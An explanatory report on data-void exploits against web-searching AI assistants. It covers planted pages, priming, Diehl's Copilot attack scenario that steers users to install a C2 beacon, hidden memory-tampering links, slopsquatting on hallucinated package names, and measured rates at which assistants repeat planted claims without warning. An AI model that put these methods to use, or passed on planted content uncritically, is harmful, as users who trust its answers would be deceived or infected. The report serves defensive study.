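# Data voids and trust transfer in AI search and copilot answers

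## What is a data void, and how does an AI assistant answer from the web?

A data void is a search term or question for which little or no reliable material exists online. The idea comes from work on search engines, but it applies equally to AI assistants. These are chatbots, copilots and AI search features that search the web and write one answer from what they find. In a data-void exploit, someone fills a data void with their own content so that a search engine or an assistant passes it on.

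*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi, 2026) illustrates this with a parent who asks an assistant whether the supplement "Ulvexa" is safe for their child. Ulvexa is a hoax. Its seller chose the name because it appeared nowhere online, published a few pages about it, and then posted in a parents' forum that nothing else had helped and that others should look it up themselves. The assistant searches, finds little besides the seller's pages, and writes a confident reply with a handful of citations.

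An ordinary results page would have shown the parent an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums at unfamiliar web addresses, with no hospital or medicines regulator among them, which would have been some reason to hesitate. The written answer removes most of these warning signs. It reads just as fluently whether it draws on three pages or three thousand, and the parent has to open the links to find out which.

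Results pages have never reliably warned users about data voids either. Google introduced warning banners for some data voids in 2022, including one for searches whose results looked unreliable, according to Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids*. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) took 1.4 million search queries that people had shared on social media and ran them through Google three times. The banner for low-quality results appeared on 0.021% of them in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none in September 2024, although many of the queries that had lost their banner still returned poor sites. The researchers also trained a model on Google's banner decisions to find similar results pages without a banner. It flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages as Google had, and a simple cut-off on the quality of the listed sites gave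 a total in the same range. Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* still describes the missing banner.

### Where the term comes from

In 2016, Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's Bing, and the researcher danah boyd were watching people on online forums discuss how to beat Google by capturing terms that hardly anyone used. Companies had long done something similar with new brand names. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that conspiracy theorists, supplement salesmen and hate groups differed from those companies because they built a whole environment of pages for curious searchers to wander into, rather than trying to bring visitors to one website. Search engines at the time always tried to return something and never told users that there was too little information.

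Golebiewski came up with the term "data void". Data & Society, the research institute that published Golebiewski and boyd's work, dates the term to May 2018, when their first paper came out, but boyd's account suggests they may have used it earlier. She also says Google preferred "information gap" because it did not want to adopt a Microsoft employee's phrase.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defined data voids as searches on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search can therefore return many pages and still be a data void. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, their name for a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page held mostly entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd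 judged that a newcomer could reach the first page fairly easily because so little had been written about the place and so few people searched for it. Fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to the second page.

### Five types

The 2018 paper described three types of data void, one of which involved no manipulation. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men because of who runs companies, how photo agencies label their pictures and what people click on. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), a fuller version of the paper, sorts the voids that manipulators can exploit into five types.

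- Breaking news: people search for a place or a name before reporters have published much about it. After the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, posters on Twitter and Reddit tied the town's name to "Antifa" and within hours had influenced the first page of results.
- Strategic new terms: manipulators invent a phrase, build content around it and then push it into public use. Members of conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" for the survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, and the phrase reached national news six years later, as the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe recounts.
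- Outdated terms: writers abandon a term while people go on searching for it. Activists and institutions once produced most of the material on "social justice"; later much of it came from opponents mocking "social justice warriors".
- Fragmented concepts: different words for one subject lead to different bodies of content. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate clusters of pages.
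- Problematic queries: the question has a false or hateful premise that serious writers seldom address in those words, such as "did the Holocaust happen?"

The boundaries between types of data void are loose. In 2018 Golebiewski and boyd listed "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, but Guerra and colleagues give it as an example of a strategic new term. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 wrote that he had typed those words into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to a white supremacist group. News coverage of the murders then filled that void with better material, and white nationalists moved to a slightly different phrase.

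A breaking-news void closes once reporting arrives, while a void around an outdated term can stay open for years. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) quotes the report's judgement that search engines can deal with problematic queries and forgotten terms much more easily than with new terms or breaking news. Search engines do not write web pages, so they cannot fill some voids until someone else publishes relevant pages.

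A data void can also produce a bad answer without an attacker. In 2024 an AI Overview, the written summary that Google places above its search results, used a piece of satire to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?" In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the feature's early errors, Google explained that practically nobody had asked this before and that hardly any serious page discussed it. A geological software provider had republished the satire on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that site.

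### From question to answer

Most assistants that search the web use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents for a question, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, writes an answer from them. Companies publish only outlines of their systems, but these describe the same main steps.

The assistant must decide whether to search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Microsoft says Copilot Chat looks for terms in the user's prompt where a search would improve the response. An obscure name makes a search more likely, because the model probably learned nothing about it in training.

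Google also decides whether to show an AI Overview for each query. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. The parent who types out a full question is therefore much more likely to get a written answer than someone who enters two keywords.

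Next the assistant rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, send a narrower query about a particular drug and a conference. If the user has turned on memory, saved facts such as a vegan diet can also shape the query. Copilot sends Bing a few words from the prompt, and users can see the exact query under a "Sources" button. Google uses a method it calls query fan-out. Given a question about a weedy lawn, the model generates several related searches at once, on herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention.

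In a data void, the answer depends heavily on which words the assistant keeps when it rewrites the user's question as search queries. A query for "Ulvexa" returns the seller's pages. A second query on the safety of children's supplements would bring in paediatric advice, so the answer might at least contain a general caution.

The queries go to a search index, which returns matching pages in ranked order. Copilot uses Bing, AI Overviews draw on Google's own index, and ChatGPT sometimes works through outside search providers. OpenAI says its ranking uses "multiple factors" but does not list them. Google says its AI features are rooted in its core ranking and quality systems, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out may account for some of this, since each extra search brings its own results.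 The cited domains were on the whole more credible than those on the first page, which is reassuring for popular subjects. But the study's trending queries are a poor guide to data voids, because many people search for them and publishers have every reason to write about them. Ranking only orders the pages that exist, so if the seller wrote all of them, the seller's page comes first.

The language model then receives the question and text from the selected pages and writes the reply, and the assistant attaches links. Google says AI Overviews generally do not make things up, because it built them to show only what top web results support. Xu and colleagues tested this by breaking the overviews into 98,020 claims and comparing each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and a further 7.0% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers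 could collect. Answers with better sources were not noticeably more faithful to them. Such a comparison measures only whether an answer agrees with its source, which matters for data voids because an overview that repeated the Ulvexa seller word for word would score perfectly.

An assistant retrieves a page when it fetches it, cites a page when it links to it, and uses a page when it puts the page's content into its answer. It may retrieve a page without citing or using it, paraphrase a page without linking to it, or link to a page without using its content. In their experiment with 56 artificial data voids, Guerra and colleagues call a page "cited" only if the answer both uses its content and links to it, and "listed" if the answer only links to it.

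Being retrieved does not make a page likely to be cited. In a preliminary test, the same researchers gave ChatGPT difficult research questions from a benchmark called BrowseComp and examined its search logs. The pages they analyzed included 229 that ChatGPT had cited and 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited, or about one citation for every forty pages retrieved. A page in a data void has fewer competitors than these pages did.

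### Planted pages and other kinds of manipulation

A planted page is a web page or post that someone publishes so that an assistant will retrieve and repeat it. The Ulvexa seller needs no access to the assistant. The model uses the page as evidence, just as it would use one from a health ministry, and every step from search to citation works as designed.

In a prompt injection, by contrast, a page or message contains text that the model follows as a command instead of reading as information, such as a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product. A filter that looks for commands can catch such an instruction, but not a plain claim that a supplement is safe. Tampering with an assistant's stored memory can affect later conversations too. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using links with hidden instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.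 These links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker places material where a developer will collect it to train a model, hoping the model will repeat the claim without searching. This can take months and may fail, whereas a planted page can work as soon as a search index includes it but stops working once the index drops it. The same page can be used in both attacks if an assistant retrieves it today and a developer's crawler copies it to train the next model.

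Generative engine optimization (GEO) is a lawful practice similar to planting pages. It means writing and placing content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it, much as search engine optimization (SEO) means making pages rank well in search results. Businesses do both openly, though Google tells website owners that many GEO "hacks" have no effect on its search. In search poisoning, criminals push harmful pages up an ordinary search engine's results by manipulating the ranking or buying advertisements. The victim still has to choose a result and visit the attacker's site, whereas a false claim on a planted page can reach the reader in the assistant's answer, without a click.

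Trust transfer happens when people who trust one party, such as a well-known company, extend that trust to something associated with it, such as an answer its assistant writes or a page on its website. The parent has never heard of the site that sells Ulvexa, but has used Google or Microsoft products for years and may judge the answer by that experience.

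## How does a planted page become an assistant's answer?

In August 2025, the security researcher Tobias Diehl gave a talk about Microsoft Copilot at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. His abstract, *Mind the Data Voids* (Diehl, 2025), describes how an attacker can fill a data void with content tied to real Microsoft topics, so that Copilot passes it on to users. One danger he names is that Copilot could tell a user how to install a command-and-control (C2) beacon, a small program that contacts an attacker's server at intervals to collect orders and send back results. Once the beacon runs on an employee's computer, the attacker has a way into the company's network.

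The abstract attributes the problem to Copilot's reliance on limited sources and its failure to validate key terms. It gives no example, but an invented one shows how this could work. Suppose an employee asks how to install the "Quorvane connector" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure is real and extensively documented, but the connector does not exist. The only pages that mention it are an attacker's, which describe it as an ordinary Azure component. An assistant that doesn't check whether Microsoft makes such a connector finds the attacker's pages and repeats their installation steps.

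The data void here combines a well-documented subject with a term that nobody else has written about. The many good pages about Azure do not fill it, because none of them mentions that the connector is fake.

A blog post about the talk, *Exploiting data voids to weaponize Microsoft Copilot for malware distribution*, divides the attack into five stages. The attacker finds a technical topic with little coverage, publishes documentation that ties the topic to malicious instructions, and makes the documentation look like Microsoft's. A user then asks Copilot about the topic and follows the steps in the answer. The harmful text arrives through retrieval, so a filter that checks only what users type would miss it.

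Public accounts of Diehl's talk conflict. According to a machine-written summary on a conference website, malware already on a computer reads its orders from Copilot's answers and never has to contact the attacker directly. That would hide an existing infection, whereas the attack in the abstract causes the infection. The talk's subtitle, which mentions delivering "C2 instructions", could fit either version. But the abstract refers to installation instructions, "initial access" and guiding users towards harmful actions, which all point to people following the answer. The abstract is also better evidence because Diehl wrote it. It describes a proof of concept and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

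### Microsoft's response

The proof of concept came from Zero Day Quest, a hacking competition that Microsoft ran to find flaws in Copilot and its cloud services. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and over $1.6 million in awards. Microsoft also promised to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for every critical issue. The post does not mention data voids or Diehl. There is no known public response from Microsoft to his demonstration, and no known fix or CVE.

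Microsoft has issued CVEs for other Copilot flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), issued in June, covers a command injection that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. The software failed to neutralize special elements in its input, a fault that engineers can correct. A data-void exploit is harder to call a fault because every step works as intended. This may be why Diehl's demonstration has no CVE, but Microsoft has not said so.

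### The attack as a chain of probabilities

A planted page harms a user only if four things happen in order. The search index has to include the page, the assistant has to retrieve it, the model has to use it in the answer, and the user has to follow the answer. For one user asking one question, the chance of all four is:

P(indexed) × P(retrieved given indexed) × P(used given retrieved) × P(followed given used)

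"Given" means that each probability covers only the cases that got through the previous step. The multiplication is exact because no step can happen without the one before it. As Guerra and colleagues point out, a model cannot use, cite or list a page it has not retrieved. The formula leaves out other routes, such as a user finding the attacker's page through a forum link.

Whether a page gets indexed depends mostly on which site hosts it. Guerra and colleagues could not observe indexing for every assistant, so they varied the visibility of the host site. They compared an established site more than six years old, new sites they had reported to Google, and new sites they left for search engines to discover.

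An assistant's search queries, and the number of other pages that match them, affect whether it retrieves a planted page. The model's use of that page then depends on what else is in its context. The BrowseComp test suggests that this second step removes most pages on ordinary hard questions. The last step depends on the user, who may ignore the answer, check it or follow it.

The table compares two questions. All the numbers are invented. Assume that the assistant reads at most ten pages before it answers.

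| Step | 300 good pages exist | Two good pages exist |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrieved, given indexed | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Used, given retrieved | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Followed, given used | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **All four** | **0.0001 (1 in 10,000)** | **0.027 (270 in 10,000)** |

A scarcity of competing pages does not affect whether a planted page is indexed, because a search engine can store a page without counting its rivals. Scarcity has its largest effect on retrieval. If 300 good pages exist, the planted page must outrank at least 291 of them to be among the ten that the assistant reads. If only two exist, the planted page can be among the ten even if it ranks last, and it fails mainly when the assistant drops the unusual term from its query.

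Scarcity also makes the model more likely to use the planted page once it is retrieved. When 300 good pages exist, the other nine pages the model reads probably cover the same point and agree with each other, but when only two exist, those nine may not address the point at all. In the example, the planted page is 45 times as likely to be retrieved and then six times as likely to be used, so the attack is 270 times as likely to succeed.

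The example keeps the last step at 0.1 in both columns to isolate the effect of scarcity on the assistant. In practice, scarcity could raise this probability too, because a user who tries to check the answer will find the attacker's pages again.

Guerra and colleagues measured the first three steps together. Across all their tests, the planted page appeared in about 31% of answers, including a few that linked to it without using its content. They did not measure how many people would have followed the advice.

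The chain starts when somebody asks the question, and few people ask about obscure terms. With the invented numbers, if 100,000 people ask the question that has 300 good pages, the attack catches ten of them on average. If 200 people ask the question that has two good pages, it catches about five. Both results depend heavily on luck, because the page is either indexed for everybody or for nobody. In the data void, the attack reaches no one half the time, because the page never enters the index, and catches about 11 of the 200 people the rest of the time.

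An attacker therefore wants a data void that people are about to search. Breaking news can supply one, but otherwise the attacker has to create the interest, as the Ulvexa seller did in the parents' forum. Guerra and colleagues call creating this interest priming. They cite the sociologist Francesca Tripodi's work on American Evangelical church groups, where people were told to look up a coming tax bill for themselves and not to trust mainstream coverage. Priming also teaches people the attacker's term, so they ask about that instead of the general subject.

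### Software packages that models invent

With software packages, a language model can both introduce an obscure term and lead people to look for it. A package is code that programmers reuse in their own programs. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. One command installs a package, and if an attacker uploaded it, the attacker's code can run during installation.

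When a model writes code, it sometimes includes a package that does not exist. The package's name is a data void because the registry has nothing under it. An attacker can register a malicious package under that name, without needing search ranking or priming. The attack works only if the model generates a name the attacker has registered and a developer installs the package.

Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso Security documented such attacks in 2023. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) reports that Seth Larson suggested their usual name, slopsquatting, in an April 2025 conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs could reveal which missing packages developers were trying to install, and so which names were most worth registering.

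The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks were popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. To find the packages each sample needed, the researchers looked for installation commands and also asked the same model twice for a list. They then compared the names with every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

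Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their packages on average, and the 13 models that anyone could download invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The true rates may have been slightly higher, because an invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real.

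An attacker also needs the model to invent the same name again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by repeating questions. But only 19% of the invented names came from more than one model.

Few of the invented names looked like typing errors. In the Python tests, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed from the nearest real name by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, so the model had confused the two languages. Just 0.17% were the names of packages that had since disappeared.

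The newest follow-up is *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), whose November 2026 version corrects the figures in earlier ones. Churilov gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek, the only one with downloadable weights, was no longer an outlier. The lowest rate was almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier.

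The comparison over time is approximate because Churilov took package names from installation commands and code rather than asking the models for lists. The study also left out coding agents that look up packages, and stronger models have since appeared.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but, by Churilov's counts, about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. An attacker couldn't register all of them, because four belong to a section of npm that an organization controls, and PyPI blocks certain names.

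Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, had appeared in the registries within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed, another was empty, and a third was a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also kept recommending at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the tests began, even though the registries had removed it.

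Churilov's list of the shared names was published by mistake in April 2026 and stayed online until November, which created an accidental experiment. In that time, one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but there was no rush to register the published names.

### Why looking the name up is not enough

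Checking that a package exists before recommending it doesn't stop an attack, because the attacker's package does exist. The check only catches names that nobody has registered, which are harmless apart from the wasted time. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen et al., 2025) calls this "the illusion of verification" and warns that attackers can add convincing documentation, which may mislead even a developer who looks further.

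Such a check can miss many wrong package names from small models that run on a user's own computer. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier trained on package names and registry data. Half of the names that the system flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so only the classifier caught them. A lookalike is not necessarily malicious, but the developer still gets the wrong package.

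Retrieval reduces invented package names but does not eliminate them. Spracklen and colleagues added descriptions of relevant, real packages to each prompt, and the rate of invented names fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for a CodeLlama model and from 16.1% to 12.2% for a DeepSeek model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar drop across eight models writing Python, from 24.7% to 11.5%. Further training on valid packages lowered the DeepSeek model's rate to 2.7%, but the model then solved 25.3% of standard programming problems at the first attempt, down from 51.4%.

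The problem extends beyond packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of the recent, popular code repositories tested. Models also invent web addresses.

### How attackers and defenders compete over a data void

Once people notice a data void, they start to fill it. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a disinformer, who wants a false claim to dominate the search results, and a mitigator, who wants a correction to dominate instead. Each side has a fixed stock of pages and may add one to the web each turn. The search engine then ranks everything again, and the side whose pages rank higher is ahead.

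The researchers score each side by adding up 1 divided by the rank of each of its pages. If a disinformer's pages are in positions 1, 2 and 5, the score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 1.7. A mitigator with pages in positions 3 and 4 scores 0.33 + 0.25, or about 0.58. One page in the top position can offset the other side's pages in positions 2, 3 and 6 combined.

Pages also have a cost, which rises with their influence. A link from a national newspaper is harder to get than a post on a new blog. The model compares three ways of choosing the next page:

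- Random: add any page from the stock.
- Greedy: add the page with the best combination of relevance and influence, whatever it costs.
- Multiobjective greedy: do the same, but count the cost against each page.

The researchers simulated the game on Wikipedia pages, using pairs of opposing subjects, such as rationalism and empiricism, to represent the two narratives. In 95% of cases, the mitigator did better with an aggressive strategy than by choosing pages at random, and the choice of strategy mattered most in the early turns. Taking costs into account made those turns less costly. The 95% is not the mitigator's win rate against the disinformer, and a mitigator with weak pages can lose even with the best strategy.

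The same paper follows a real case. In mid-2017, when searches for Nellie Ohr returned very little, her name entered a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. Followers of the QAnon movement posted unverified claims about her on Reddit and Twitter, and large conservative outlets repeated her name in 2018. The paper reconstructs the Google results over time by running the search with successively later end dates. Pages that used her to discredit the investigation filled the results first. Debunking pages then rose, and the two groups overtook each other several times before the results settled after about two years. The corrections were most prominent when mainstream news organizations took up the story.

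This model covers only ranked search results, but a correction can also lower two of the probabilities in the chain for an assistant. It can compete with the planted page for retrieval, and it can make the assistant less likely to repeat the false claim if both pages are retrieved. Microsoft would be a powerful mitigator for the imaginary Quorvane connector, because its documentation already ranks well for Azure searches. One official page saying that no such component exists might be enough.

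However, Microsoft would first have to know about the term. Mannino and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the exact keywords, but in Diehl's attack the attacker chooses them and can publish before anyone else has heard of them. Users may already have followed the instructions by the time a defender notices.

Package names are a simpler case because only one party can hold a name at a time. Whoever registers a name first fills the data void completely, unless the registry intervenes. Registries can block a name before an attacker registers it, and npm replaces some malicious packages with harmless placeholders. Thirteen of the names suggested by the models Churilov tested led to such placeholders. Reserving all 205,474 names from the 2024 study would be impractical, especially as new models invent more, but reserving the 104 names that all five newer models have in common would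 be more manageable.

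## How often does one planted page get through?

In an experiment published in October 2026, Guerra and colleagues found their planted pages in 156 of 504 answers (31%) from live assistants. The rate varied widely. Pages on new sites that nobody had reported to Google never got through, while Gemini repeated or linked to pages on an established site 78% of the time.

### Building 56 harmless data voids

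Two of the researchers wrote 90 short false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, divided among the five types of data void. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Another was that places without sensors or automated decisions are called "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and a third was that governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

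The rest of the team checked that each claim had a data void around it. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything relevant, and a claim passed if the model searched the web and reported finding little or nothing. Fragmented concepts were an exception, because a search was supposed to find some material on the ordinary concept behind the unfamiliar wording. The team also dropped claims that might hurt someone who came across them by accident, such as one promoting an invented medical regimen. They kept 56 claims, 10 to 12 of each type.

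ChatGPT-5.2 then wrote a 700- to 1,000-word web page for each claim, styled like a professional publication. Each page included a few invented details to help identify answers that drew on it. For example, the page about red aircraft described a fictitious "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", so an answer that reported the study's findings had almost certainly used that page.

Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT 23 of their questions. Seventeen of the answers denied the claim. The other six connected it with some real concept, and three of those also added unsupported statements. ChatGPT therefore handled these data voids fairly well while they were empty.

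The researchers put 20 pages on the established site, 21 on the new sites they reported to Google, and 15 on the unreported new sites. Google indexed the pages on the established site and the reported sites within two days. AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the established site's pages.

The questions were short, because someone who has heard a rumour rarely remembers all of it. In one, a visitor to the air show asks why so many of the small planes are red. The researchers wrote a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of each question. They put all three versions to ChatGPT-5.2 through its ordinary website. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, they used programming interfaces, after checking that these behaved like the consumer versions.

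One full run tested 56 voids with three assistants and three tones, giving 504 answers. The researchers repeated the run daily and used the one from 25 days after launch, when, for each assistant, more than 80% of the voids had the same outcome as in the previous run. Only 66% to 77% of the voids kept the same outcome throughout the last five days, so two people who ask the same question a few days apart may get different answers, one with the planted page and one without.

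An attack can take less than 25 days. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 8 of 10 AI search platforms cited the researchers' posts about an invented concept within seven days.

### The host site matters most

In 144 of the 156 successful cases, the answer used the planted page's content and linked to the page. Five answers used the content without a link, and seven only listed the page as a source. The table shows the share of answers in which the planted page appeared in any of these ways.

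| Assistant | Established site (20 voids) | New site, reported to Google (21 voids) | New site, not reported (15 voids) | All 56 voids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| **All three** | **56%** | **29%** | **0%** | **31%** |

The overall success rate is 31%, or 42.3% without the unreported sites. The researchers gave unreported sites fewer voids because they expected those sites to do badly, so the 31% partly reflects their choice of mix. Weighting each kind of site equally would have given about 28%. Neither the 31% nor the 28% is an estimate of how often real attacks work, because nobody knows what mix of sites real attackers use.

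The zero result for unreported sites comes from 135 answers but only 15 pages. Even if 18% of such pages could get through, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. Search engines might also have discovered some of the pages after the 25 days.

The three assistants have almost the same overall rate, but their rates differ on particular kinds of site. Gemini let planted pages through twice as often as ChatGPT on the established site, but only a third as often on the new sites reported to Google. All three assistants faced the same pages on each kind of site, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the researchers' statistical model has no term for the combination of assistant and site, so its finding that the assistants do not differ holds only on average.

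The difference may come from search. Gemini searched through Google, while the researchers could not determine which search services ChatGPT used. If Google's ranking favours sites with a long history, that would explain both of Gemini's results. Users cannot take advantage of this, because they don't know in advance where an attacker has put a page. Judging by Gemini's 14%, companies that run assistants can probably keep out many planted pages by being wary of new sites. But the 78% shows that a site's age is a poor guide to whether a new page on it can be trusted.

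### How to read the odds ratios

Guerra and colleagues report most of their effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which some factor multiplies the odds.

For a typical void, averaged over all the conditions, the model puts the odds of success at 0.08, which is a probability of about 7%. The odds ratio for an established site is 17.5. The calculation for a page on such a site is:

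new odds = 0.08 × 17.5 = 1.4

new probability = 1.4 ÷ (1 + 1.4) = 58%

The odds are 17.5 times as high, but the probability is only about eight times as high. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities overstates the effect, especially when the event is common.

The odds ratio of 17.5 is also large because the model compares each kind of site with the average of all three, and the unreported sites, which never succeeded, pull that average far down. In the same model, new sites that the researchers reported to Google have an odds ratio of 3.43. Dividing 17.5 by 3.43 gives about 5.1, which is a better measure of the advantage an established site has over a new, reported one.

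The 504 answers are also not independent, because each void accounts for nine of them. A page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about it, while eight of the 41 pages on established or reported sites appeared in none of theirs. The model includes differences between voids, which account for nearly 37% of the variation left over after its six factors. The experiment did not identify what makes some voids easier to exploit than others.

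### Breaking news was easiest and loaded questions were hardest

Planted pages got into 49% of answers about breaking news, 33% for strategic new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries, which assume a conspiracy. Adjusted for the host site and the other factors, the odds ratios are 3.57 for breaking news and 0.29 for problematic queries. The other three types do not differ reliably from the average.

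Guerra and colleagues suggest that a recent date and a real event help a breaking-news page, and that loaded questions may make a model more cautious, but they tested neither explanation. The result on fragmented concepts could be due to competition from better pages, because a search for an odd synonym can still find good material on the original subject.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the claim. The 5G claim never appeared in an answer, even when it was planted on the established site. On the same site, a claim that large technology companies are using AI governance to build a "global control grid" appeared in four of nine answers. A much more mundane claim, that companies set marketing budgets by rating their teams' excitement, appeared in eight.

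The researchers also avoided the cases that worry people most. Their breaking-news pages were about exhibitions, conferences and funding announcements, not shootings or disasters, and their conspiracy claims excluded familiar falsehoods such as those about vaccines. The types may rank differently in a real emergency, when reporters publish quickly and far more people are searching.

### Page features, choice of assistant and tone

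Guerra and colleagues first compared 15 features of pages that ChatGPT did and did not retrieve or cite, using the same BrowseComp questions with which they had studied its retrieval. Pages with evidence-like content, such as statistics and precise technical terms, had higher odds of being retrieved and of being cited. Pages with fluent prose had lower odds of both, and pages stuffed with keywords were less likely to be retrieved. Because the researchers compared existing pages, they could not tell whether adding a feature to a page would change its chances.

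In the main experiment, 46 planted pages had five features that had looked promising, and 10 had none of them. The features brought no detectable benefit, and their estimated effect was slightly negative, possibly because a page with hardly any competitors does not need to look better than they do. A defender's filter trained to spot signs of GEO would therefore probably miss some planted pages that work just as well.

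The choice of assistant and the tone of the question also made no detectable difference. Planted pages got into 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. One would expect that order, but differences of this size could be chance.

Failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests. They used these to check whether the data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than a chosen limit. They set two limits, a twofold and a 1.5-fold change in the odds.

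All the assistants, all the tones and both kinds of page stayed within the twofold limit. Under the stricter 1.5-fold limit, page features passed, but assistant and tone as a whole did not. Among individual assistants and tones, only Sonar Pro and the neutral tone passed.

A twofold change in odds is still large, since doubling the odds would raise a page's chance of success from 31% to 47% and halving them would lower it to 18%. The tests also compare each tone with the average of all three. If excitement doubled the odds and scepticism halved them, both effects would be at the twofold limit, yet the odds for the excited user would be four times those for the sceptical one. The estimated gap is much smaller, with excited questions having about 1.7 times the odds of sceptical ones. A sceptical question can't be relied on to keep a planted page out, but the experiment does not rule out a modest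 benefit.

Other tests do find differences between assistants, but which ones do best varies by test. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode relied on a planted article about an invented brand over the brand's own website, and only ChatGPT did not. Gemini recommended risky shops least often but still relied on the planted article, so switching assistants is not a dependable defence.

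### Most answers carried no warning

An assistant that repeats a planted page can still warn the user that it found only one source. Guerra and colleagues looked for such warnings in the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, excluding the seven that only listed a planted page. They counted any nearby expression of doubt, from "not yet confirmed" to advice not to rely on the source. ChatGPT-5.2 sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked the classifications.

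Only 40 of the 149 answers (27%) carried a warning. The other 109, or 21.6% of all 504 answers, passed on the planted claim without one. Among answers about pages on established or reported sites, that share was about 30%.

Warnings appeared in 41% of the answers that repeated a planted page in response to a sceptical question, compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones. Combining these figures with the success rates shows that neutral questions produced a planted claim without a warning 25% of the time, excited questions 24% and sceptical questions 15%. The researchers found that the effect of tone on warnings was statistically reliable, but they did not test the combined figures.

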